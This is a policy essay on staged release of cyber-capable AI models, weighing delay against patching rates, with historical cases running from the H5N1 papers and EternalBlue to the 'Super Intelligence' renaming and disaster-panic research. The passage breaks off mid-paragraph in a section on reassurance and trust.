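Suppose 1,000 machines share an unknown flaw that a new model can find. On day 0 the developer gives the model only to defenders, who find the flaw at once. Writing a patch takes them 14 days, the average for serious flaws in the *Project Glasswing* (2026) update that Anthropic posted in May. Owners then install the patch at a steady rate, so that half of the remaining machines get it every *h* days. If attackers get a comparable model on day *T*, the number of machines still exposed is

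1,000 × (1/2)^((*T* − 14)/*h*)

as long as *T* is later than day 14. Before then, all 1,000 are exposed.

Estimates of *h* vary widely. Cybernews' *Exploited vulnerabilities reveal hackers' push for control* gives Microsoft's median of about two weeks for Windows workstations and says network appliances can go unpatched for more than a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* reports that Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using. Verizon's median for a similar set of flaws was 43 days (IT Brew's *By the numbers*), so 87 may be too pessimistic.

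The table uses three dates for when attackers gain the capability. Day 30 assumes that the model is released publicly after a month's delay and that attackers can get around its safeguards. The other two dates come from an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which Moody's cites, that open-weight models trail the best models in cyber skills by four to seven months.

| Machines | Exposed on day 30 | Exposed on day 120 | Exposed on day 210 |
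|---|---|---|---|
| Workstations (*h* = 14 days) | 453 | 5 | 0 |
| Moody's median (*h* = 87 days) | 880 | 430 | 210 |
| Slow appliances (*h* = 365 days) | 970 | 818 | 689 |

Releasing the model to everyone on day 0 would have exposed all 1,000 machines at once. A month's delay therefore protects more than half of the workstations but only 3% of the appliances.

Now suppose attackers steal the model, or get a similar one elsewhere, on day 10. No patch exists yet, so all 1,000 machines are exposed, and the remaining 20 days of the delay protect nobody. Continuing the delay may even do harm, because defenders outside the chosen group still have no comparable tool.

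If the company that makes the machines isn't in the chosen group and nobody looks for the flaw until the public release, a delay only postpones the harm. Attackers and defenders both start on day 30 instead of day 0, and the patch arrives on day 44 instead of day 14. The same number of machines are exposed for the same length of time, but a month later.

The table probably makes delay look more protective than it is, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports Rapid7 figures in which attackers took an average of three days to exploit newly disclosed serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026. That average covers only exploited flaws, and Microsoft counts about 2,000 of those among nearly 383,000 disclosed since 1999. But an owner who is slow to install a patch for an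 exploited flaw is in danger whether or not the model is public.

### The bird flu papers

In the autumn of 2011, two papers under review described how the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. One was from Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin. H5N1 seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for both studies.

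The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts on research that someone could misuse. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could only advise, and the government passed its advice to the journals as a request. The editors agreed to wait but wanted the government to find a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them.

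The government never set up such a system. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists, concluded that nobody could build one quickly enough and favoured publishing the papers in full after a further delay. People who monitored the virus in birds could use the details to check whether the same mutations were appearing in nature.

The board met again at the end of March to read the revised papers and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It said the papers didn't seem to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that the findings could help with monitoring. Fouchier had also made clear that ferrets infected through the air hadn't died. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this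 result.

The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and got one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about four and six months after the board's first recommendation.

Officials and scientists used some of that time. Flu researchers suspended experiments of this kind for about a year, and the US government issued a new policy for reviewing risky research. But the delay kept the details from defenders as well as attackers, so it gave the people monitoring the virus no head start. Nobody has publicly traced an outbreak to either paper. That doesn't show whether the delay helped, because full publication in December might have been just as harmless.

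### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA found a flaw in the way Windows shares files and wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency used the exploit for more than five years and gathered a great deal of intelligence with it. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw, the company would have repaired it and the exploit would have stopped working on updated machines. The NSA's silence therefore delayed repairs, whereas supporters of a delayed AI release want repairs to start early.

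In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published one of the tools, EternalBlue. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread between computers by itself. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the damage within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

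Owners of Windows computers had 59 days to install the patch before the WannaCry attack. At Moody's median patching rate, about 62% of machines would still have lacked it by then. Five years' warning would have left far fewer machines exposed, but probably still some, because some victims ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely patched.

The NSA may also have lost its advantage earlier than it knew. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group that others have linked to China was using versions of some of the agency's other tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared.

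### How the US government decides whether to reveal a flaw

American agencies are supposed to put flaws like the one EternalBlue exploited through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the agencies' competing interests. The process dates from about 2010, but the White House didn't publish its charter until November 2017, six months after WannaCry. Officials haven't said whether the EternalBlue flaw went through it.

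An agency that learns of a flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more business days to say whether the flaw matters to them and whether they want to reveal it. If they disagree, specialists from each side try to agree. A board from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, the CIA and the Pentagon, then decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials. If the board chooses to reveal the flaw, the government normally tells the software's maker within seven business days. If not, the board reviews the flaw every year.

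Under the charter, the board considers how widely people use the software, how likely attackers are to discover or learn of the flaw, and how many users would install a patch. These are roughly the quantities in the worked example. The board weighs them against what the government could learn or do by using the flaw. The charter exempts some flaws, such as those covered by confidentiality agreements with foreign partners or private sellers.

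Outsiders can't tell how well the board estimates any of this. The government has released few official figures. It reported revealing 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had kept secret after an earlier review, but didn't say how many it still held.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, the first major AI release of 2026 to be limited for defenders' benefit. No government ordered this, though the company had been discussing the model's cyber skills with American officials. Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 other organisations that would use the model for defence, including JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known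 for its security. It had also found a flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project on 2 June, including power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group mostly lacked. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need tools this strong. Restrictions were still in place six months after the launch. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that in October Anthropic moved the partners into a new programme with three levels of access, and that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the least restricted level.

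Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months of June. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 80 days after the Mythos announcement, and said it was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. OpenAI had safeguards, so this doesn't mean attackers had caught up. But a government that planned around Anthropic's forecast would have had less time than it expected.

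Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to a survey by Anthropic. Anthropic thinks the real number is at least five times higher. Neither figure shows how many were fixed. The public rarely knows what a partner has repaired, though Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox are an exception.

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, has better records. Anthropic scanned it directly and reported flaws to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) copied the company's totals as of 22 May, which were 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026). That is about 99 new patches a month. At that rate, the maintainers would need almost four years to patch the other 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. The real backlog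 is probably smaller, because Anthropic can miss unannounced patches and some reports are wrong.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. Its author, Patrick Garrity, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. He also found 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he could credit to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger doesn't record all of the project's results. He took a jump in duplicate entries as evidence that other people were finding the flaws while the reports were pending. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so those entries are weak evidence that others were finding the same flaws.

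The number of people available to check and repair software flaws now limits progress more than the number of flaws found. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the company began sending unverified reports to maintainers who had agreed to take them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones.

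Even after a maintainer patches a flaw, devices remain vulnerable until they are updated. Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, encryption software used in billions of devices, which could have let a criminal run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the code. Anthropic's total counts such a flaw as patched once the code is fixed, regardless of how many devices still run the old version.

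The security writer Bruce Schneier found the shortage of patches strange and objected to Anthropic's withholding of the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic partly answers this objection by publishing a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description of a flaw, when it records the flaw. Once it releases the description, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that the text hasn't changed since Anthropic published the hash. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is serious or even real.

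Garrity found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, and he thinks this undermines the claim that the model's findings were so dangerous. But attackers would also have used few of the flaws if the delay had worked and defenders had patched the rest before attackers noticed them. Rapid7 reported in October that AI had greatly increased the discovery of flaws without a matching increase in attacks, which fits both explanations. Neither side can say how many attacks an immediate public release would have caused.

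The restricted programme has produced a long list of unrepaired flaws. A thief who copied the list would have many possible starting points for an exploit like EternalBlue, which the NSA developed for its own use. Anthropic, by contrast, intends to get the flaws fixed.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The White House asked OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traces the request to talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. She says this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

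The preview began on 26 June with the 20 or so partners that the government had approved, and OpenAI didn't publish their names. The Indian Express's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* reports that OpenAI sent officials a list and received feedback, and that the criteria for approval were unclear. So the public can't check whether the approved customers maintained important software or were just large clients.

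OpenAI widened the preview in early July and scheduled the public release for 9 July, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI deschide accesul public la cele mai de vârf modele GPT-5.6*. The restricted period therefore lasted 13 days. At Anthropic's average of two weeks per patch, a partner that found a serious flaw on the first day would probably still have been fixing it when the public got the model. There is no public count of what the partners found or fixed.

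The delay may also have helped by giving OpenAI time to improve its safeguards. OpenAI said it would use the preview to test whether they stopped misuse without blocking ordinary work. Better safeguards can keep hindering attackers after the 13-day delay ends, even if nobody repairs any flaws during the preview. But OpenAI had already spent several weeks testing the safeguards, and it hasn't shown how much the extra two weeks improved them.

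OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that this kind of restriction "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". OpenAI, which wanted to sell Sol, argued that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In its tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't put together a working attack by itself. OpenAI conceded that such tests can't capture every way of combining the model with other tools.

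Some of Anthropic's figures support OpenAI's point about defenders. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By the end of that period, maintainers of open-source software had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says the businesses patched more because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The flaws in the two totals may also differ greatly in severity. Still, many defenders were able to patch a lot of flaws without the strongest model, as soon as they had a useful one and control over the software.

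Officials didn't publicly answer the objection. A White House official told Gold only that the administration was working with the companies "to develop shared approaches for addressing the challenges of scaling this technology". According to The Tech Portal, officials wanted to examine the model before millions of people had it because hostile governments and criminals could use it to find flaws and automate attacks. This is a reason for a review, but it doesn't explain why 20 customers was the right number or what would happen to defenders who weren't on the list.

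OpenAI's objection is strongest for a defender whose software nobody in the approved group maintains, such as a hospital that depends on a small supplier. Officials could reduce the harm to such defenders by choosing partners who can repair the software that most people depend on, and by adding suppliers left out of the first group, as Anthropic did in June. They would need to know which suppliers those are.

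### The hold on British testing

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices behind the GPT-5.6 request. Politico reported it on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

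Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and offered it only to some American organisations. The company said it was working with the government to reach more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The report of the request gave no end date, and there is no public record of what the American organisations repaired in the meantime.

A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to go first because "they're American companies and this has been our policy". The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That order makes sense for software that only American agencies use, or for weaknesses in how those agencies set up their networks. It makes much less sense for a flaw in Windows, because Microsoft sends the patch to Britain and the United States at the same time.

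UK AISI also tests models, so the hold restricts something different from what the GPT-5.6 preview restricts. The institute had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks in full, which helped outsiders judge whether Anthropic was exaggerating. While the hold lasts, the British government has to rely on the developer or on Washington to learn how dangerous a new model is to the computers in its hospitals.

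## How governments present a new technology to the public

British officials can ask their own experts to question what the US government tells them about a new model, but most people will have only an official announcement and the news reports about it. Whoever prepares the announcement decides when to release it, which facts to put first, who answers questions, what to call the technology and what to leave out. American officials had made most of these decisions about the atomic bomb before the public knew it existed.

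### August 1945

*Restricted Data* (2021), Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, describes how the leaders of the Manhattan Project prepared a public account of the atomic bomb. They knew they couldn't hide the bomb's existence once they had used it, and they expected reporters and scientists to start guessing at once. They hoped the account would satisfy enough curiosity to protect the details that mattered. Wellerstein treats this publicity as part of the secrecy system.

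General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, recruited William Laurence, the science reporter of *The New York Times*, in the spring of 1945. Laurence toured the secret sites, watched the first test in July and drafted most of the press releases. Officials found his draft of a presidential statement too grandiose. Arthur Page, a public relations executive at AT&T and a friend of the secretary of war, wrote the version that President Truman approved.

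Truman was meeting Stalin at Potsdam when he approved the statement announcing the atomic bomb. He told Washington to release it when ready, but not before 2 August, the day he was due to leave. The White House issued it on 6 August, about 16 hours after the attack on Hiroshima. The statement gave the bomb's power, the project's cost of $2 billion and the general location of its plants. It described Hiroshima as "an important Japanese Army base". The city contained a large military headquarters, but most of its roughly 300,000 inhabitants were civilians. Truman didn't mention casualties or radiation.

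Wellerstein has argued that Truman may have believed Hiroshima was a mainly military target. If so, his staff had misinformed him, and he passed the mistake on to the public. A president who knows a secret AI project only through short briefings could also pass on mistakes.

Americans had almost no other account to compare with the official one that week, and 85% approved of the bombing in a Gallup poll. The press releases alone don't explain that support, since the country was at war and expected the bomb to end it. Laurence, who had helped write the government's account before covering the bomb for his newspaper, watched the Nagasaki attack from an observation plane and won a Pulitzer Prize for his reporting.

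### The Smyth Report

On 12 August the War Department released a much longer account by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. He explained the physics of fission and how the project had produced uranium-235 and plutonium, but left out the implosion method used in the Nagasaki bomb and most of the chemistry and engineering. Broadly, he could include a fact if readers needed it to understand the project and it would give a rival little help.

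Henry Smyth wrote in the preface to his 1945 report on the atomic bomb that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed. He didn't expect most of them to follow the science, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain it to everyone else. Princeton University Press sold more than 120,000 copies of the report. Supporters of early disclosure about AI now expect academics and journalists to explain it to the public in a similar way.

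The report also set the limit on what project scientists could disclose. Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed or obtained information beyond what was in the report, without permission, risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. A physicist could give a public lecture without guessing what was still secret, and officials could recognise a breach by comparing the lecture with the report.

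Removing a detail from a published account can draw attention to it. The first printed version of the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, had a sentence about how the by-products of fission can interfere with a reactor. The Princeton edition omitted that sentence, but the Russian translation included it, so somebody in Moscow had evidently compared the two English versions.

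Smyth focused on physics because it was the safest part to publish, so readers saw the bomb project as a triumph of physicists, although it had depended just as much on chemists, engineers and factory workers. A government could similarly give the public a distorted picture of an AI system, without saying anything false, by publishing only the test results it considered safe to release.

### Officials deny that radiation is killing people

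Two days after the bombing of Hiroshima, newspapers printed a claim that the ruins would stay deadly for 70 years. It came from Harold Jacobson, a scientist who had done minor work for the Manhattan Project. The War Department issued a denial from Robert Oppenheimer the same day. Government agents questioned Jacobson, who withdrew the claim. The department was largely right, because the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs both exploded high in the air and left little lasting contamination on the ground.

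But thousands of survivors were falling ill from radiation they had absorbed during the explosion. The Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett described their deaths in London's *Daily Express* on 5 September. American officials dismissed such reports as Japanese propaganda. Groves took about 30 reporters to the test site in New Mexico to show them how little radioactivity remained, and Laurence wrote on his paper's front page that this disproved the stories from Tokyo. A reading taken in the desert two months after the test could show very little about the radiation that people underneath a bomb had absorbed when it exploded. In November Groves told senators that doctors considered radiation "a very pleasant way to die".

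The US Strategic Bombing Survey, another government body, reported in June 1946 that radiation had probably caused at least 15 to 20% of the deaths. Groves may have believed his first denials, since his scientists had expected the blast to kill nearly everyone close enough to receive a fatal dose of radiation. But he made them before he had evidence from Japan, and he had strong reasons to want them to be true.

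The officials were right about contaminated soil but wrong about sick people, and a newspaper reader would have found it hard to separate the two questions. Readers could similarly confuse two questions about an AI system if an official truthfully said that it had not escaped its developer's computers and nobody asked whether it had tried to.

### Announcing the Soviet bomb

On 3 September 1949 an American plane picked up radioactive dust over the Pacific, five days after the first Soviet test. A panel of scientists concluded on 19 September that the dust came from an atomic bomb. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, urged Truman to tell the public immediately. Truman hesitated because he wasn't sure the evidence was good, and because Britain had just devalued the pound and he worried about adding to the alarm.

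On 23 September 1949, President Truman announced that the government had evidence of an "atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union. He avoided the word "bomb" and said Americans should always have expected other countries to develop atomic energy. He didn't explain how the government knew. By speaking first, he kept the public from learning the news through a leak or a Soviet boast. Moscow replied two days later with a vague statement about blasting for construction work, and claimed to have had the secret of the bomb since 1947.

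The public stayed calm after the announcement of the Soviet atomic test. The announcement had much more effect inside the government, where it strengthened the officials who wanted a hydrogen bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on one to continue. The 20 days between the plane's detection of the test and the announcement did some good, because the scientists used them to check the evidence. Truman remained unconvinced, and in January 1953, just after leaving office, he told a reporter he doubted that the Soviets had a working bomb.

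### Stealth aircraft and an election

On 22 August 1980, about ten weeks before the presidential election, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences couldn't intercept. President Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and his opponent, Ronald Reagan, was calling him weak on defence. Reagan accused the administration of giving away a military secret to help Carter's campaign.

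Brown replied that the secret was already out. More people had learned of the programme as it grew and as Congress debated new bombers, and *Aviation Week*, *The Washington Post* and ABC News had all reported on it that month. He said that denying the programme was no longer credible, so he had confirmed that it existed and tightened the protection of technical details. Carter added that the programme hadn't been secret until his administration classified it.

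The behaviour of William Perry, Brown's deputy for research, weakened this defence. Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of *Armed Forces Journal*, had held back an article on stealth since 1978 at the Pentagon's request. A few days before the press conference, Perry briefed him and cleared him to publish, provided he did so by 21 August. If Perry had only been responding to leaks, he would have had no need to arrange another story for the day before the press conference. A House subcommittee chaired by a Democrat, Samuel Stratton, investigated the disclosure and criticised it.

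Both sides could be partly right. Leaks may have forced the administration to speak, and it may then have done so in the way that helped Carter most. Outsiders can rarely tell the two motives apart when the people who control a secret also choose when to reveal it. A date fixed in advance by a public rule would remove much of the suspicion. The Pentagon first showed the public a photograph of its stealth fighter, the F-117, in November 1988, two days after the presidential election and too late to help a candidate.

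### From "artificial" to "Super"

The Trump administration renamed AI in 2026. Trump had objected to the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he told an AI summit that he couldn't stand the name, according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*. Yeni Şafak's *Trump opens poll proposing new name for artificial intelligence* reports that in September 2026, days after calling safety concerns a "hoax", he asked his online followers to choose between Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence. He then told the United Nations General Assembly that the name would be "Super Intelligence", which had not been one of the options, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump a anunțat că SUA va redenumi oficial inteligența artificială*. He said the usual label "makes it sound fake", according to Townhall's *Donald Trump Just Declared War on This Term* (2026).

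On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't laws, and must not acknowledge the old term, "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The White House fact sheet adds that it will keep agencies focused on expanding what the technology can do and where people use it. Neither reason concerns risk. According to Hindustan Times, the administration had a more political motive, to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

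The executive order defines Super Intelligence the same way federal law already defines artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The definition probably covers spam filters. The science adviser had until 28 November to propose a new legal definition to the president.

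Researchers used "superintelligence" for decades to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. An official who needs to tell the public that such a system now exists will have trouble saying so in the government's usual terms, because agencies already apply "superintelligence" to everything from chatbots to software that sorts email. People who hear the word every day may not notice when an official means it literally.

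### Who adopted the name

Federal agencies complied quickly. The Marine Corps told its staff to switch to the new name on 23 October, and on 13 November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web address, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The office's programmes and the rules on privacy and responsible use stayed the same. The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)), and CAISI became CAISSI. On the administration's new website, the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes executive orders from 2025 as orders on Super Intelligence, although Trump's order didn't require anyone to rewrite older documents.

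Few people outside the executive branch adopted Trump's new term for artificial intelligence. In early October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", and later that month he attacked *The Wall Street Journal* for using the term. He promised to ban it in "all relevant documents, and everything else", according to The Korea Times' *Trump says he will ban term artificial intelligence* (2026), but IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) notes that the order binds only the executive branch. In late November he criticised a Fox News presenter and claimed that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the new term mandatory. The commission regulates financial markets and has little authority over broadcasters, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial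 Intelligence’ Searches* (2026).

The Treasury pressed other members of the International Monetary Fund to accept the new term, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump plans to ban term 'artificial intelligence'*. The National's *Trump to ban the term AI 'in all relevant documents'* (2026) reports that the fund declined. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, but Sam Altman kept OpenAI's name. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, defended the change and recalled that John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", later wished he had chosen something else.

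Even Republican politicians mostly ignored the order. A *Washington Post* analysis, reported in The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag*, found that only one in 12 of their online posts about AI used the new term. By contrast, almost all of Trump's allies had adopted "Gulf of America". In Federal Reserve panel discussions, speakers said "AI" 141 times and the new terms 25 times, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

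Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that a politician gains a very powerful tool if he can get everyone who shapes the public's language to adopt his vocabulary. Trump did not get them all to adopt his. In 1945 reporters used the government's words because they had no others, but by 2026 hundreds of millions of people had used AI systems and already had a name for them. A government would have more influence over the name of a secret system.

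### Whether the new name changed opinions

There is no good evidence that the order improved public opinion of Trump's handling of AI. A Quinnipiac University poll from the week before the order found that 25% of Americans approved and 58% disapproved (NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」*). A later poll for ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos put approval at 30% (The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*). The two pollsters used different samples and questions, so the five-point difference doesn't show that opinion improved.

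Americans still had a poor view of AI itself in October. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the poll for ABC and its partners, 57% called it bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

CNN's data analyst Harry Enten thought the new name, "super intelligence", might backfire, because 88% of Americans had said in another poll in September that they worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. He also found that people in all 50 states searched Google for "artificial intelligence" more than for "super intelligence". TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* reports that American searches for the new term roughly tripled before settling down. But people search for a term when they wonder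 what it means, so the increase is weak evidence that they liked it.

The Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses now asks about their use of "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", with a note giving the old name. The new wording may have confused people. Between two consecutive surveys, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9% and "yes" barely changed. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has shown the wording caused this, and the bureau hasn't said when it changed the question. A pollster could test this cheaply by asking half of a sample about "AI" and the other half about "Super Intelligence".

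### China's account of AI

The Chinese government has more control over the press, and mostly presents AI as a useful tool for the economy. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, healthcare and public services. The target is more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told senior officials that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Abroad, Chinese diplomats describe AI as a technology that every country should share, and offer to help poorer countries use it. Superintelligence is a small part of these messages.

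The Chinese government also controls when the public sees a new technology. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player of the board game Go, in all three games of a match in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The authorities had told Chinese media not to show the match live, according to an instruction published by the website China Digital Times, so many Chinese viewers did not see it live. Two months later the State Council announced a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the public heard a great deal about it.

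Chinese people report warmer feelings about AI than Americans do. In an Ipsos survey cited by Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans, though the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Official messages may have contributed to this optimism, but so may fast economic growth and daily use of AI in payment and shopping apps. In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, Zeng, Chan and Schäfer compared a state newspaper with posts on the social media app WeChat and found little criticism in either, so the optimism isn't confined to official outlets.

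Surveys can't show how the Chinese public would react to bad news that officials had withheld. Censorship may keep approval high until people see a failure for themselves, and officials would then have few independent sources to vouch for them.

### Talk of a race

The White House's new website says that America "is in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Republicans in Congress generally thought the country must not fall behind China in AI, according to NOWnews. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if no real race exists. Leaders who believe they are racing may treat safety work and cooperation as ways to lose, and rivals who hear such talk may start to compete. Their case rests mainly on argument, with few measurements. The missile gap fits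 their warning, since American politicians promised more missiles to win a contest in which the country was already ahead.

Two experiments suggest that such language influences ordinary people somewhat, though not always as expected. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Zhang and Dafoe showed randomly chosen groups different messages about AI competition with China. Respondents tended to agree both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers. Those who had read about the risks of an arms race favoured cooperation more than investment.

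Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) had about 3,000 Americans read about either a "war" or a "race" against climate change. Those who read about a "war" saw more urgency and were more willing to change their behaviour. But a race against China could be considerably more frightening than a race against climate change, because it has a human opponent who might win. The experiment did not follow people for long or measure what legislators did.

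### Whether people panic

Some officials would delay news of a transformative system because they expect the public to panic. Sociologists who study disasters have looked for mass panic since the 1950s and seldom found it. They define panic as headlong flight in which people stop caring about one another. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the field, concluded that panic is rare, usually brief, and occurs mainly when people think their last way out is closing. More often, people look for information, find their families and help strangers. On 11 September 2001, more than 99% of the people below the impact floors of the World Trade Center got out alive, according to federal investigators, and survivors mostly described an orderly descent.

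*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) argues that officials often fear a public panic that doesn't come, and that this fear leads them to withhold information people need. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows what can follow. Company and government spokesmen contradicted one another for two days. Pennsylvania's governor then advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. The advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 within 15 miles left. They drove away calmly, so this was a large overreaction to official advice they had reason to doubt, rather than a panic.

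Most of this research concerns fires, floods and explosions that people can see. News about AI would be closer to a financial shock, where there is more reason to fear a stampede. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023. Each had a sensible reason to hurry, because the last in line might get nothing. Their situation resembled that of people in Quarantelli's work who see an exit closing.

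AI has already caused a market shock. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for a company, as investors worried that DeepSeek's cheap model would reduce demand for chips. DeepSeek had published the model a week earlier, so investors were reacting to a new interpretation of public information. To prevent the fall, a government would have had to control the commentary as well as the facts. Nvidia's shares recovered part of the loss the next day, and no bank or payment system failed. Warning market regulators before an announcement could help them prepare, which is a case for delaying it by hours or days rather than months.

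### Reassurance and trust

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered experiments to test how vague reassurance affects trust. Their representative samples totaled more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read a clear account of a new Covid-19 vaccine's good features, some read a clear account of its bad ones, and others read a vague, reassuring message about it.

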